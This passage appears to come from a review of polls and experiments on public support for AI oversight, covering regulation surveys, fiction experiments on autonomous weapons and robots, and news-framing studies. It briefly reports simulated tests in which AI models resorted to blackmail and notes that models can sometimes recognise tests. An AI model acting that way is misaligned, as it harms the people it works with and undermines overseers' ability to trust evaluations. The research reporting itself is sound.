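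The respondents also read a long explanation of what "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI would be able to do and which companies were building it. It said that many researchers thought the step from one to the other might take months or even weeks, and it included both the benefits promised by proponents and the risks raised by critics. Pollsters have to explain unfamiliar terms, and respondents did not simply absorb the warnings, since 83 per cent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Still, these are the opinions of people who had just spent several minutes thinking about superhuman AI, which most voters have not done.

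The AI Policy Institute provides the cleanest test, because it varied the alternatives within a single survey. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. But when the choice was between the ban and no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting a lack of regulation more than they were calling for a ban, which seems right.

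Support for banning local data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, also depended on the alternative offered. Fifty-seven per cent of voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one without any AI-specific rules. When the alternative included safety requirements and protections for workers, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38 per cent.

The institute's highest figures come from statements that voters could agree or disagree with. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84 per cent that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, a habit called *acquiescence bias*. These statements are also easy to agree with because they leave out who would hold the switch, how it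 would work, and what would happen to a hospital that depended on the system if somebody switched it off.

The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both want stricter control of AI, but outright distortion of their poll numbers seems unlikely. The AI Policy Institute publishes its full question wording, and in 2023 it paid the established pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions, with similar results. Campaigners can more easily influence results through the alternatives they offer. In the institute's survey, the case for no regulation was that users should bear all the responsibility for illegal activity. Few opponents of AI laws would put it that way, and many would point to existing laws on product liability or fraud. A better-described alternative would probably have won more than the 8 per cent this one received.

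The polls suggest that between a fifth and a third of Americans prefer stopping AI development to milder measures, and that about two-thirds would accept stopping if they thought the only alternative was doing nothing. Politicians can therefore cite polls accurately to claim either that voters want a pause or that they don't.

### Who should apply the rules

Americans are much less enthusiastic about those who would have to apply the rules. Fox News (2026) polled 1,005 registered voters in late January and found that 63 per cent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. Most groups were doubtful, but 57 per cent of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement and 55 per cent of Republican men were confident. People presumably judge a government's ability to regulate partly by who is running it, so the stable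 total may hide a rise in confidence among Republicans and a fall among Democrats after the presidency changed hands in 2025.

The political parties do no better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, but 39 per cent said that neither could do a good job. Only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of it. Company leaders fare worst. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in them, including 45 per cent who had none.

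In the Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, Americans' views on who should oversee AI depended on the task. Respondents could name more than one body. For writing the rules, 54 per cent named the government and 53 per cent named companies working together. For testing AI systems before release, 72 per cent named independent experts, 48 per cent named the government and 37 per cent named individual companies. Many Americans seem to want something like the arrangement in accounting, where lawmakers set the standards and outside auditors check the books.

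Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations ranked highest, and the companies that develop AI came fourth. But respondents who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first for both expert-level and superhuman AI. These respondents also often supported an immediate pause, so they may have been saying yes to many of the options, or may have assumed that the companies building AI know best how to stop it.

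The popularity of scientists should encourage anyone designing an overseer, and it fits Tom Tyler's finding that people accept decisions from an authority that seems neutral. But no international scientific organisation has the power to decide which AI systems a company may build. Respondents were rating a body that had never disappointed them, whereas Americans have watched federal agencies for decades. A scientific agency would soon have a record too, and blocking a popular product would turn some people against it.

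Preferring one overseer to another is also different from trusting it. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred government-led to company-led safety standards by 62 per cent to 24. This is consistent with the Fox News result, because people can think the government will do a poor job and the companies a worse one.

Worry about AI does not increase people's trust in those who might control it, and may reduce that trust. In Bryson Gillette's poll, one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 30 per cent of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. A general suspicion of powerful institutions could cause both the worry and the distrust.

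### What predicts support for legal rules

Researchers can learn more about where support for AI regulation comes from by analysing how poll answers relate to one another. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) does this with a telephone survey that the German government's press office commissioned in June 2023. Of the 1,506 respondents, all aged 14 and over, 90 per cent wanted legal requirements for AI.

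Cremaschi and colleagues built a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect the survey questions. Each question has a table of probabilities that depends only on its "parents", the questions whose arrows point to it. If an arrow runs from voting intention to support for legal rules, for example, the table gives the probability of support for voters on the left and on the right. The probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the entries:

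P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A computer searched for the diagram that best fitted the data without using too many arrows. It repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and the final diagram contains the arrows that turned up often enough. The researchers ruled out some arrows beforehand, because an opinion about AI can't change someone's age, and they assumed that it doesn't change how someone votes either.

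Three variables were directly linked to support for legal rules. The most important was what people thought of the rules the European Union was then preparing. Support was 93 per cent among those who found the EU's rules not strict enough, 92 per cent among those who found them appropriate, and 73 per cent among those who found them too strict. Support was also higher among voters on the left than on the right (94 per cent against 88), and among people who had recently come across AI in the media than among those who hadn't (92 per cent against 82).

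To compare the variables, Cremaschi and colleagues use the *Sobol index*, the share of the variation in one answer Y that a single variable X accounts for:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The paper reports that people's view of the EU rules explains 32.9 per cent of the difference between supporters and opponents, voting intention 13.4 per cent and media exposure 12.3 per cent. These figures look too high. Putting the published probabilities into the paper's formula gives about 4.5 per cent for the view of the EU rules and about 2 per cent for each of the others. The ranking stays the same, but almost all of the difference remains unexplained.

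The fear that AI will become uncontrollable is the variable most relevant to the claim that frightening images of AI create demand for oversight. About 70 per cent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that they had this fear. More fearful respondents were more likely to want stricter rules. Of those who strongly agreed, 48 per cent thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 per cent of those who strongly disagreed. But the fear hardly predicts whether people want legal rules at all. Expected support, calculated from the published tables, is about 91 per cent among the most fearful respondents and 88 per cent among the least. Even people who don't fear uncontrollable AI mostly want it to be subject to law, as they presumably do cars and medicines.

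This is partly a ceiling effect, since no variable can make much difference when 90 per cent say yes. The arrows also don't prove what causes what. Someone may find the EU's rules too weak because they already want tough laws. Although 77 per cent of respondents had never heard of the EU's rules, only 8 per cent said they didn't know whether the rules were appropriate, so many must have formed their opinion during the phone call.

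### From an answer to an unwelcome decision

None of these polls can show whether stories about AI affect people's answers. Even if a poll found that people who had seen *Ex Machina* were more likely to support safety tests, those people might have watched the film because they were already interested in AI. To find out whether the film changes people's views, researchers have to choose at random who sees it.

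How firmly people hold their views is also difficult to tell. The general wish for rules looks solid, because every pollster finds it, whatever the wording. Opinions about particular measures are softer, as the data centre example showed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) finds that 71 per cent of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But a voter may prefer such a candidate, other things being equal, and still vote for the opponent because of taxes or abortion.

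Acceptance is the hardest to measure. People who use AI every day have the most to lose from a pause, but 48 per cent of them are worried about AI, according to Rutgers University. They may be glad when an agency steps in, or angry at losing an assistant they rely on for six months. A pollster could describe a specific agency, failed test and product, then ask whether the company should comply and whether respondents would switch to a foreign product in the meantime. A conjoint experiment in seven countries comes somewhat closer to this than ordinary polls do, because participants had to weigh the features of a proposal against each other. But these answers are predictions, and people who have never lost a product to an AI regulator may not know how they would react. Pauses that companies impose on themselves don't show this either, since no outside authority has overruled anyone.

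## Experiments with films, novels and the label "killer robots"

Campaigners often assume that a film can change public opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to win public support for measures against AI risk, counts *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the works that mobilised the public. People who chose to watch the film may have been worried already, so experiments that assign viewers at random are a better test. In the main experiments on fiction, the question closest to AI oversight was whether to ban weapons that choose their own targets. None of the questions covered audits or pauses.

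### A frightening name

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. If the critics are right, fewer people should oppose the weapons when a pollster describes them in less dramatic language.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this soon after the campaign began. She reports on the blog Duck of Minerva that 1,000 Americans answered two questions, each with two versions. The first was about letting machines make targeting decisions. Half of the respondents read about "weapons" in dry military language, and half about "lethal robots". The second was about the campaign for a ban, which was called either the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". With either wording, a majority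 opposed the weapons and a majority supported the campaign. Nearly 40 per cent of respondents strongly opposed the weapons. The differences between versions were within the margin of error.

With 500 people in each group, that margin is about six percentage points, so Carpenter could have missed a small effect. The label may also frighten some people and strike others as silly, both of which she had considered. If both happened, the average would barely move. Even if the label didn't change opinions, it did seem to attract journalists, which people in the campaign told her had been its main purpose.

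Opinions did change in an experiment that another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, published in 2016. Support for autonomous weapons rose among Americans who read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons offend the "public conscience", a standard in the laws of war. Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz's scenarios contained only arguments in favour. She wrote that he would have been the first to protest if she had told respondents about weapons that turned on their masters.

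Horowitz replied that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their answers may be "non-attitudes", opinions they form only because someone asks. In a real debate, politicians and campaigners supply the context, and an experiment can imitate them. He added that someone who opposes autonomous weapons may simply oppose weapons. Carpenter's survey had already found strong opposition, so he had left out unfavourable scenarios and tested whether favourable ones could weaken it. Carpenter answered that he had asked people to think only about military necessity, and so to ignore their consciences. She seems right about conscience, since people can find a weapon useful and still think it wrong. But his point about unformed opinions applies to many polls on AI.

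Horowitz was defending his own article, not criticising the label test, and the two sets of results are quite compatible. The frightening name hardly changed people's views, even though unformed opinions ought to be easy to sway, while claims about what the weapons would do changed them a good deal. Even those claims may have less influence elsewhere. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that experimenters have questioned almost only Americans and often described the targets as terrorists, which may raise approval.

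### Science fiction fans and everyone else

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then studied the films themselves in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarise on the website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards. Asking about the films first reminded people of science fiction, a technique psychologists call *priming*. The survey also tested the "killer robots" label again.

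Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first. Only the keenest viewers showed this pattern, which explains the "Yes and no" in the paper's subtitle.

Science fiction fans were more opposed to the weapons, but whatever drew them to the genre may also explain their opposition. Their stronger reaction after a reminder of the films is better evidence that the films themselves played a part, because the order of the questions was random. But the fans were a small section of the sample, where chance patterns are more common. For everyone else, the experiment shows that a list of film titles has little effect, though the films themselves may still have had one.

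When Americans explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, and Young and Carpenter conclude that people fear the weapons themselves. That is probably true of many respondents, but people do not always know what has influenced them, as the Budapest interviews suggested.

Counting films has another drawback. Carpenter (2013) pointed out in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* that American films and television series differ greatly in how they portray lethal robots. Two people who have each seen ten of them may therefore have learned opposite lessons.

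### Stories about rebellion

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found a clearer effect. Their three experiments involved 272 adults and about 700 college-age people. In each experiment, one group read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, a novel in which young people rebel against a cruel government, and watched scenes from the film. A control group answered the questions without reading or watching anything first.

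Participants rated how justified various actions are "if a government is perceived as unjust". The table combines the three experiments, with all answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | *The Hunger Games* | Control group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed rebellion is justified | 27 | 20 | Yes |
| Violent protest is justified | 27 | 21 | Yes |
| Property damage is justified | 34 | 28 | Yes |
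| Cyber-attacks are justified | 34 | 30 | Yes |
| Civil disobedience is justified | 73 | 74 | No |
| Trust in politicians | 39 | 37 | No |
| Intention to take part in politics | 63 | 60 | No |
| Support for open debate | 81 | 77 | Yes |

The story made people more tolerant of violent resistance, but their average answer on armed rebellion was still much closer to "never" than to "always". It did not make them more cynical or apathetic, an effect that critics of dark fiction often fear.

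Jones and Paris also tested which part of the story mattered. In the first experiment, *Divergent*, another series about young rebels, had much the same effect. In the second, violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no such politics, had no significant effect. In the third, some participants saw real news about the Thai anti-government protests of 2013 and 2014. Jones and Paris write in Good Authority that the news had little effect, while the fiction again made people readier to justify violence. But the third experiment is the weakest. Support for violent protest and for armed rebellion was only five points higher among people who saw the fiction than in the control group, and neither difference was significant. The differences were larger when the comparison was with people who had watched the news.

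Participants who already knew *The Hunger Games* were somewhat more tolerant of violence to begin with, but the extract and clips did not affect them significantly differently from other participants, although the experiments were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Science fiction fans, by contrast, reacted more strongly than others.

Of these results, this one bears most directly on whether people will accept an overseer's unwelcome decision, because the story changed people's views on defying authority. The authority in *The Hunger Games* is the villain. A film about an inspector who abuses her powers might make viewers readier to defy a real AI regulator, and a film about a reckless company might do the opposite. Nobody seems to have tested either. The survey questions also assumed that people saw the government as unjust, so they do not show whether the story made anyone think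 worse of their own government.

### A film about a helpful robot

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, showed 56 students a whole film instead of clips. Twenty-nine were randomly assigned to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he is building a time machine. Afterwards the students rated, on five-point scales, how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly, how well such robots fitted their own principles and self-image, and how willing they would be to use one.

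The robot film made the idea clearer by a full point, and nearly all of that gain remained about two weeks later. The film did not significantly increase the students' willingness to use a robot. The difference was 0.16 points with a standard error of 0.25, so the real effect could plausibly range from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance, because they found an indirect route. The film made the idea clearer, a clearer idea went with a closer fit to the students' self-image, and a closer fit went with more willingness. Multiplying the three steps gives the size of this indirect effect:

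1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

This indirect effect was significant. But the total effect was only 0.16, and the film's direct effect was 0.03, so other routes must have lowered willingness by about 0.17. One possible reason, Appel and colleagues suggest, is that some people like a technology less once they understand it. Only the first of the three steps comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations, which would also appear if some students had liked robots from the start. The film clearly taught students what a care robot might do, but the study doesn't show whether it made them want one.

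The experiment also measured *transportation*, or absorption in a story, in which viewers stop noticing their surroundings and share the characters' emotions. Psychologists think this helps stories persuade because absorbed people are less inclined to argue with them. Both films were equally absorbing, at about 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and absorption did not change the results.

Audiences also separate fiction from reality to some extent. Appel and colleagues cite work by Rapp and others in which people answering questions about the real world relied less on information from a fantastic story than from an everyday one. In a thesis on attitudes to robots, Naneva found that people rated the same robots more favourably when they thought the robots were real rather than fictional.

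### Years of viewing

Cultivation theory, which began with research on television in the 1970s, is about slower effects. It holds that people who watch a great deal of television gradually come to see the world as television presents it, through repetition more than through any single programme. Transportation may contribute to this if each absorbing story has some lasting effect.

The theory also predicts *mainstreaming*, in which heavy viewers from different groups become more alike. SciCommBites' *The Power of Once Upon A Time* describes an example from gene-editing research. Liberals who watched more science fiction were less optimistic about the technology than other liberals, and conservatives who watched more were less concerned than other conservatives.

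Most of the evidence is correlational, because researchers can't control what people watch over a lifetime. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered an online survey about copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable, two technologies that so far exist only in fiction. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for making planets habitable, on scales from 0 to 4. Immersion accounted for nearly all of the link for planets but hardly any of it for mind uploading. Following science news was also associated with support for both technologies.

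The result for mind uploading is surprising, since science fiction often makes it look horrible. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, for example, a man keeps copied minds as imprisoned servants. Riek, Adams and Robinson similarly found, in a survey of 287 people (*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*), that those who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots. The gentler films, such as *WALL·E*, seemed to contribute most.

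People who watch a lot of science fiction tend to favour mind uploading and like robots, but the keenest viewers also oppose autonomous weapons. This pattern is hard to explain if science fiction simply teaches its audience to fear machines. Viewers may draw different lessons from different stories, or people who enjoy new technology may also enjoy science fiction but make an exception for weapons. Surveys taken at a single time can't separate these explanations. When Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same Americans twice in 2020, science fiction viewing on its own did not predict any change in support for AI.

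### Newer experiments and the missing ones

Most of the experiments on fiction predate today's chatbots and agents. Participants in those experiments knew talking machines mainly from films, while people can now compare a film with an assistant on their phone. The comparison may make the film less convincing, or it may make the plot seem more plausible.

Newer experiments have mostly dealt with other subjects. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* reports that short texts and videos reduced negative attitudes to such robots, but it measured emotional rather than political outcomes. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* compared short accounts of harm from AI. The most compelling was a made-up story about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

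*The As-If Machine* (2026) has a stronger design. Its two experiments tested stories that participants wrote with an AI system, using details about themselves, against an expert's story and a placebo, such as a story about meeting a celebrity. The researchers had about 300 people in each group and could expect to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, while Appel and colleagues, with 56 students, could reliably have detected only a difference of at least about 0.75. But the stories in *The As-If Machine* were about science funding and satellite security.

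Two major documentaries about AI came out in 2026. *The AI Doc* premiered at the Sundance festival and opened in March (Tallerico, 2026, *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*). Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* names *Ghost in the Machine*, which links Silicon Valley to eugenics, as the other. No published experiment appears to test how either film, or any recent feature film about AI, affects support for oversight. The nearest study from that year, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers 89 people who attended a talk about a non-fiction book. An experiment registered in June, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), assigns people to different videos and measures support for AI regulation, but most of its other outcomes are about jobs, income and redistribution.

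Bode et al. (2024) observed in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that scholars know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public. This is still true.

### Why one more film may change so little

Even a good experiment with a new film could miss most of the effect that earlier films have had. Suppose that each film about runaway AI closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap between a viewer's opinion and the films' view. After 50 films, about 92 per cent of the original gap has closed, and the next film closes less than half a per cent of it. An experimenter who shows her that film will find no effect, although films have shaped nearly all of her opinion. The numbers are invented, but the pattern would fit the results for *Robot and Frank*, which had its clearest effect on an idea that was still new to most students.

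The control group is also a problem, because even people who have never seen *The Terminator* have come across its plot in jokes, headlines and conversations.

Positive results are also hard to extrapolate. If one extract and a few clips raise tolerance for armed rebellion by seven points, ten times as much exposure will not necessarily raise it by 70. The effect may fade within days, or the next film may have the opposite effect.

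Fiction can also affect policy without changing public opinion. Jones and Paris mention Daniel and Musgrave, who found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers shaped parts of American foreign policy under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. An experiment with ordinary viewers would not detect this influence, because it depends on what a few officials read.

Longer experiments would help with some of these problems. Researchers could give one randomly chosen group a year's supply of films in which AI escapes control and another group different films, then ask both groups whether a regulator should be able to withdraw an AI assistant they use every day. However, both groups would still have grown up with the same stories.

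## Experiments with news articles and risk warnings

News articles are easier to test than films because people can read them in minutes and researchers can change a single fact or phrase. Several large experiments since 2024 have used articles, headlines or short statements about AI. Most found that a short text can change what people believe. The effects on policy views were smaller, and there is little evidence about what people do afterwards.

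### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

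Three randomly chosen groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

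The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three would look significant by chance alone.

| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
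|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI is capable of causing catastrophe (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI is capable of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI is capable of causing present harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven ratings of present harms rose, mostly by amounts that could be chance. They should have fallen if extinction warnings crowded out other worries. The seventh, in the second study, fell by 0.42 points, but the drop narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

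The warnings had a modest effect. They moved participants by a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, which is noticeable. On the ten-point scale, the same participants moved by only 0.31 points, about half as much relative to the length of the scale.

These experiments tested whether individual readers get distracted, and a reader can easily worry about two things at once. Institutions have tighter limits, since a newspaper has only one front page and a regulator that hires ten experts on loss of control may not have the money for ten on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, points out that the experiments don't show what happens to agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

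*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions. It argues that critics who make this claim have to show that the alleged effects exist, that talk of extinction caused them, and that they draw attention from present harms. For instance, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI. The paper accepts that a warning could distract if it were purely about future systems and openly played down current harms.

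### Human-like wording and a packet of catastrophes

Critics also fear that readers overestimate AI when journalists write that a model "thinks" or "decides". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Americans with no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants.

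Two of the packets explained language models and two explained recommendation systems, like those that suggest films. For each technology, one packet used human-like wording and the other avoided it. For example, one version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet contained verbatim excerpts from three articles about dangers from AI: a white paper on catastrophic risks, a news report on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as he left Google, and a research article by Anthropic about simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

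Human-like wording made little difference to any of the 13 outcomes, which included fear of losing control of AI and views on who should be held responsible for its mistakes. The catastrophe packet had clearer effects. After reading it, people rated AI's impact on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

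BF₁₀ = P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)

Here H₀ is the hypothesis that the packet had no average effect, and H₁ is the hypothesis that it had some average effect. Because H₁ doesn't specify the size of the effect, the researchers also had to state in advance which sizes were plausible. For questions with five-point answers, they used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point.

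For confidence in safety testing, the Bayes factor was 36.87, meaning the answers were about 37 times more probable if there was a real change than if there was none. For AI's impact on society, it was 147,324. A reader can update her opinion by multiplying the odds she previously gave a change by the Bayes factor. If she thought the odds were ten to one against a change in confidence in testing, they would now be 36.87 to 10 in favour, a probability of about 79 per cent. If she started with the same odds for the impact on society, she would end up almost certain of a change.

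Ratings of AI's impact fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. The Bayes factor of 147,324 measures how strong the evidence is for that drop, not how large the drop was.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also support the absence of an effect. On safety testing, the data were about eight times more probable if human-like wording made no difference than if it did. Hou and colleagues count anything above 3 as moderate evidence and anything above 10 as strong, so this is moderate evidence against an effect. A small effect could still build up over years of reading. But Americans already describe AI in increasingly human terms unprompted, and a few more human-like verbs in a news article seem to change little.

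### Less faith in testing

The result on safety testing matters most for oversight, but it has two weaknesses. Only 97 people read the catastrophe packet, and the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. Participants first said how far testing can eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and protect people from harm, and later said how far it can prevent harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Confidence might have fallen just because the second set of questions was harder to answer optimistically.

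Readers of the other packets answered the same two sets of questions, so their answers provide a check. The table shows each packet's average change on five-point scales.

| Packet | Readers | Humans may lose control | Safety testing works | AI is good for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
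| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Catastrophes | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Confidence in testing rose in all four of the other groups, by 0.18 points on average. The second set of questions was therefore probably easier, and the catastrophe packet may have lowered confidence by about half a point, more than the raw drop of 0.32. The explanatory packets may also have raised confidence by making the technology seem orderly. Either way, the questions are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

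By the same comparison, the packet about catastrophes probably made its readers more afraid of losing control of AI than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues found no clear change in this fear among them, but the later statements on the subject were much stronger (one was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off). Agreement fell in every group, and it fell least among those who had read about catastrophes.

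This is a problem for audits. A campaigner for mandatory safety tests will naturally describe what could go wrong without them. Readers may then be more willing to have the government intervene but less willing to believe that a test would help. They might prefer a pause or a ban, or conclude that nothing can be done. An auditor who later certifies a model as safe would also find it hard to reassure them.

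No published experiment seems to have measured both effects in the same people. Hou and colleagues did not ask about support for regulation, so the first half of this argument depends on other studies.

Readers may have been right to lose some confidence in testing, because models can sometimes recognise a test. But the Anthropic article in the packet described a problem that safety testing had exposed, so readers could as easily have concluded that testing is useful. Nobody has tried a version of the packet that explains what testers found, what they missed and what happened next.

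### From beliefs to policy

Hou and colleagues included the catastrophe packet partly because of an earlier experiment by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Its main finding is its title, *Framing affects support for the development of artificial intelligence in the United States*. However, support for developing AI is not a measure of support for oversight.

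Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, asked about regulation directly. They gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans no text, good news about AI and the environment (it can save energy in buildings) or bad news (it uses as much electricity as whole countries). Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist, but the source made almost no difference. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100.

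Bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 29 points, and good news raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged 42 in the control group, changed much less. It rose by 5.4 points after bad news and fell by 4.2 points after good news, though the fall could be chance (p = 0.069). Only the journalist's version of the good news lowered support significantly, by 6.0 points, so the abstract's claim that positive messages lowered support for regulation is too strong.

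Even the effect of bad news is only borderline significant. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. This is legitimate because they had registered their predictions, but a two-sided test would double the p-value from 0.027 to 0.054. If the estimates are right, a 29-point shift in belief went with a shift of about 5 points in policy views. Many people already supported regulation for other reasons, and one more reason did not change their position much.

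The largest experiment with policy outcomes was about jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read a statement in which a fictitious politician promised growth and new jobs from automation and AI, warned of job losses and worse working conditions, or presented both sides. Each statement ended with matching policy proposals. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and could choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign.

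| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

In all three countries, despite their different institutions, the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention but did not make participants noticeably more willing to sign. "Intervention" can include subsidies for AI as well as limits on it. When participants picked specific policies, all three statements raised support for constraints on large technology companies by similar, marginal amounts, so reading about the subject may have mattered more for these choices than the politician's pessimism.

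Battiston and colleagues conclude in their subtitle that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the warning. Almost 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3 per cent did.

One field experiment suggests that personal experience with AI does not teach people more than articles do. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 workers and randomly gave them either a human manager or an algorithm that assigned their tasks. Working for the algorithm affected their job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had made no difference to their views on whether governments should use AI in policing, welfare or education, regardless of whether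 they had liked the experience.

Expert commentary did change those views. Sceptical workers became more favourable after reading that AI can make decisions more accurate and consistent, and support fell among those who read about racial bias. Perhaps people don't see what a task-assigning program has to do with welfare policy until somebody explains it. The study was about governments' use of AI, and an audit of an AI company may seem even more remote from everyday experience. If so, people who use chatbots every day may not work out for themselves why anyone should inspect these systems.

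### An evening at Harvard

A live argument gives people more to think about than a few headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke to about 180 people at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better able to understand human values. The audience asked questions at the end.

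Kestin and Soares report the results of the evening's surveys in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Eighty-nine attendees answered both before and after the event. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies go largely unimpeded. The median answer rose one range, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. This overstates the shift, because 54 of the 89 did not change their answer and the average rose by only about 6 percentage points.

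The people newest to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is consistent with the talk having worked by giving people arguments that were new to them, although ten experts are too few to show much.

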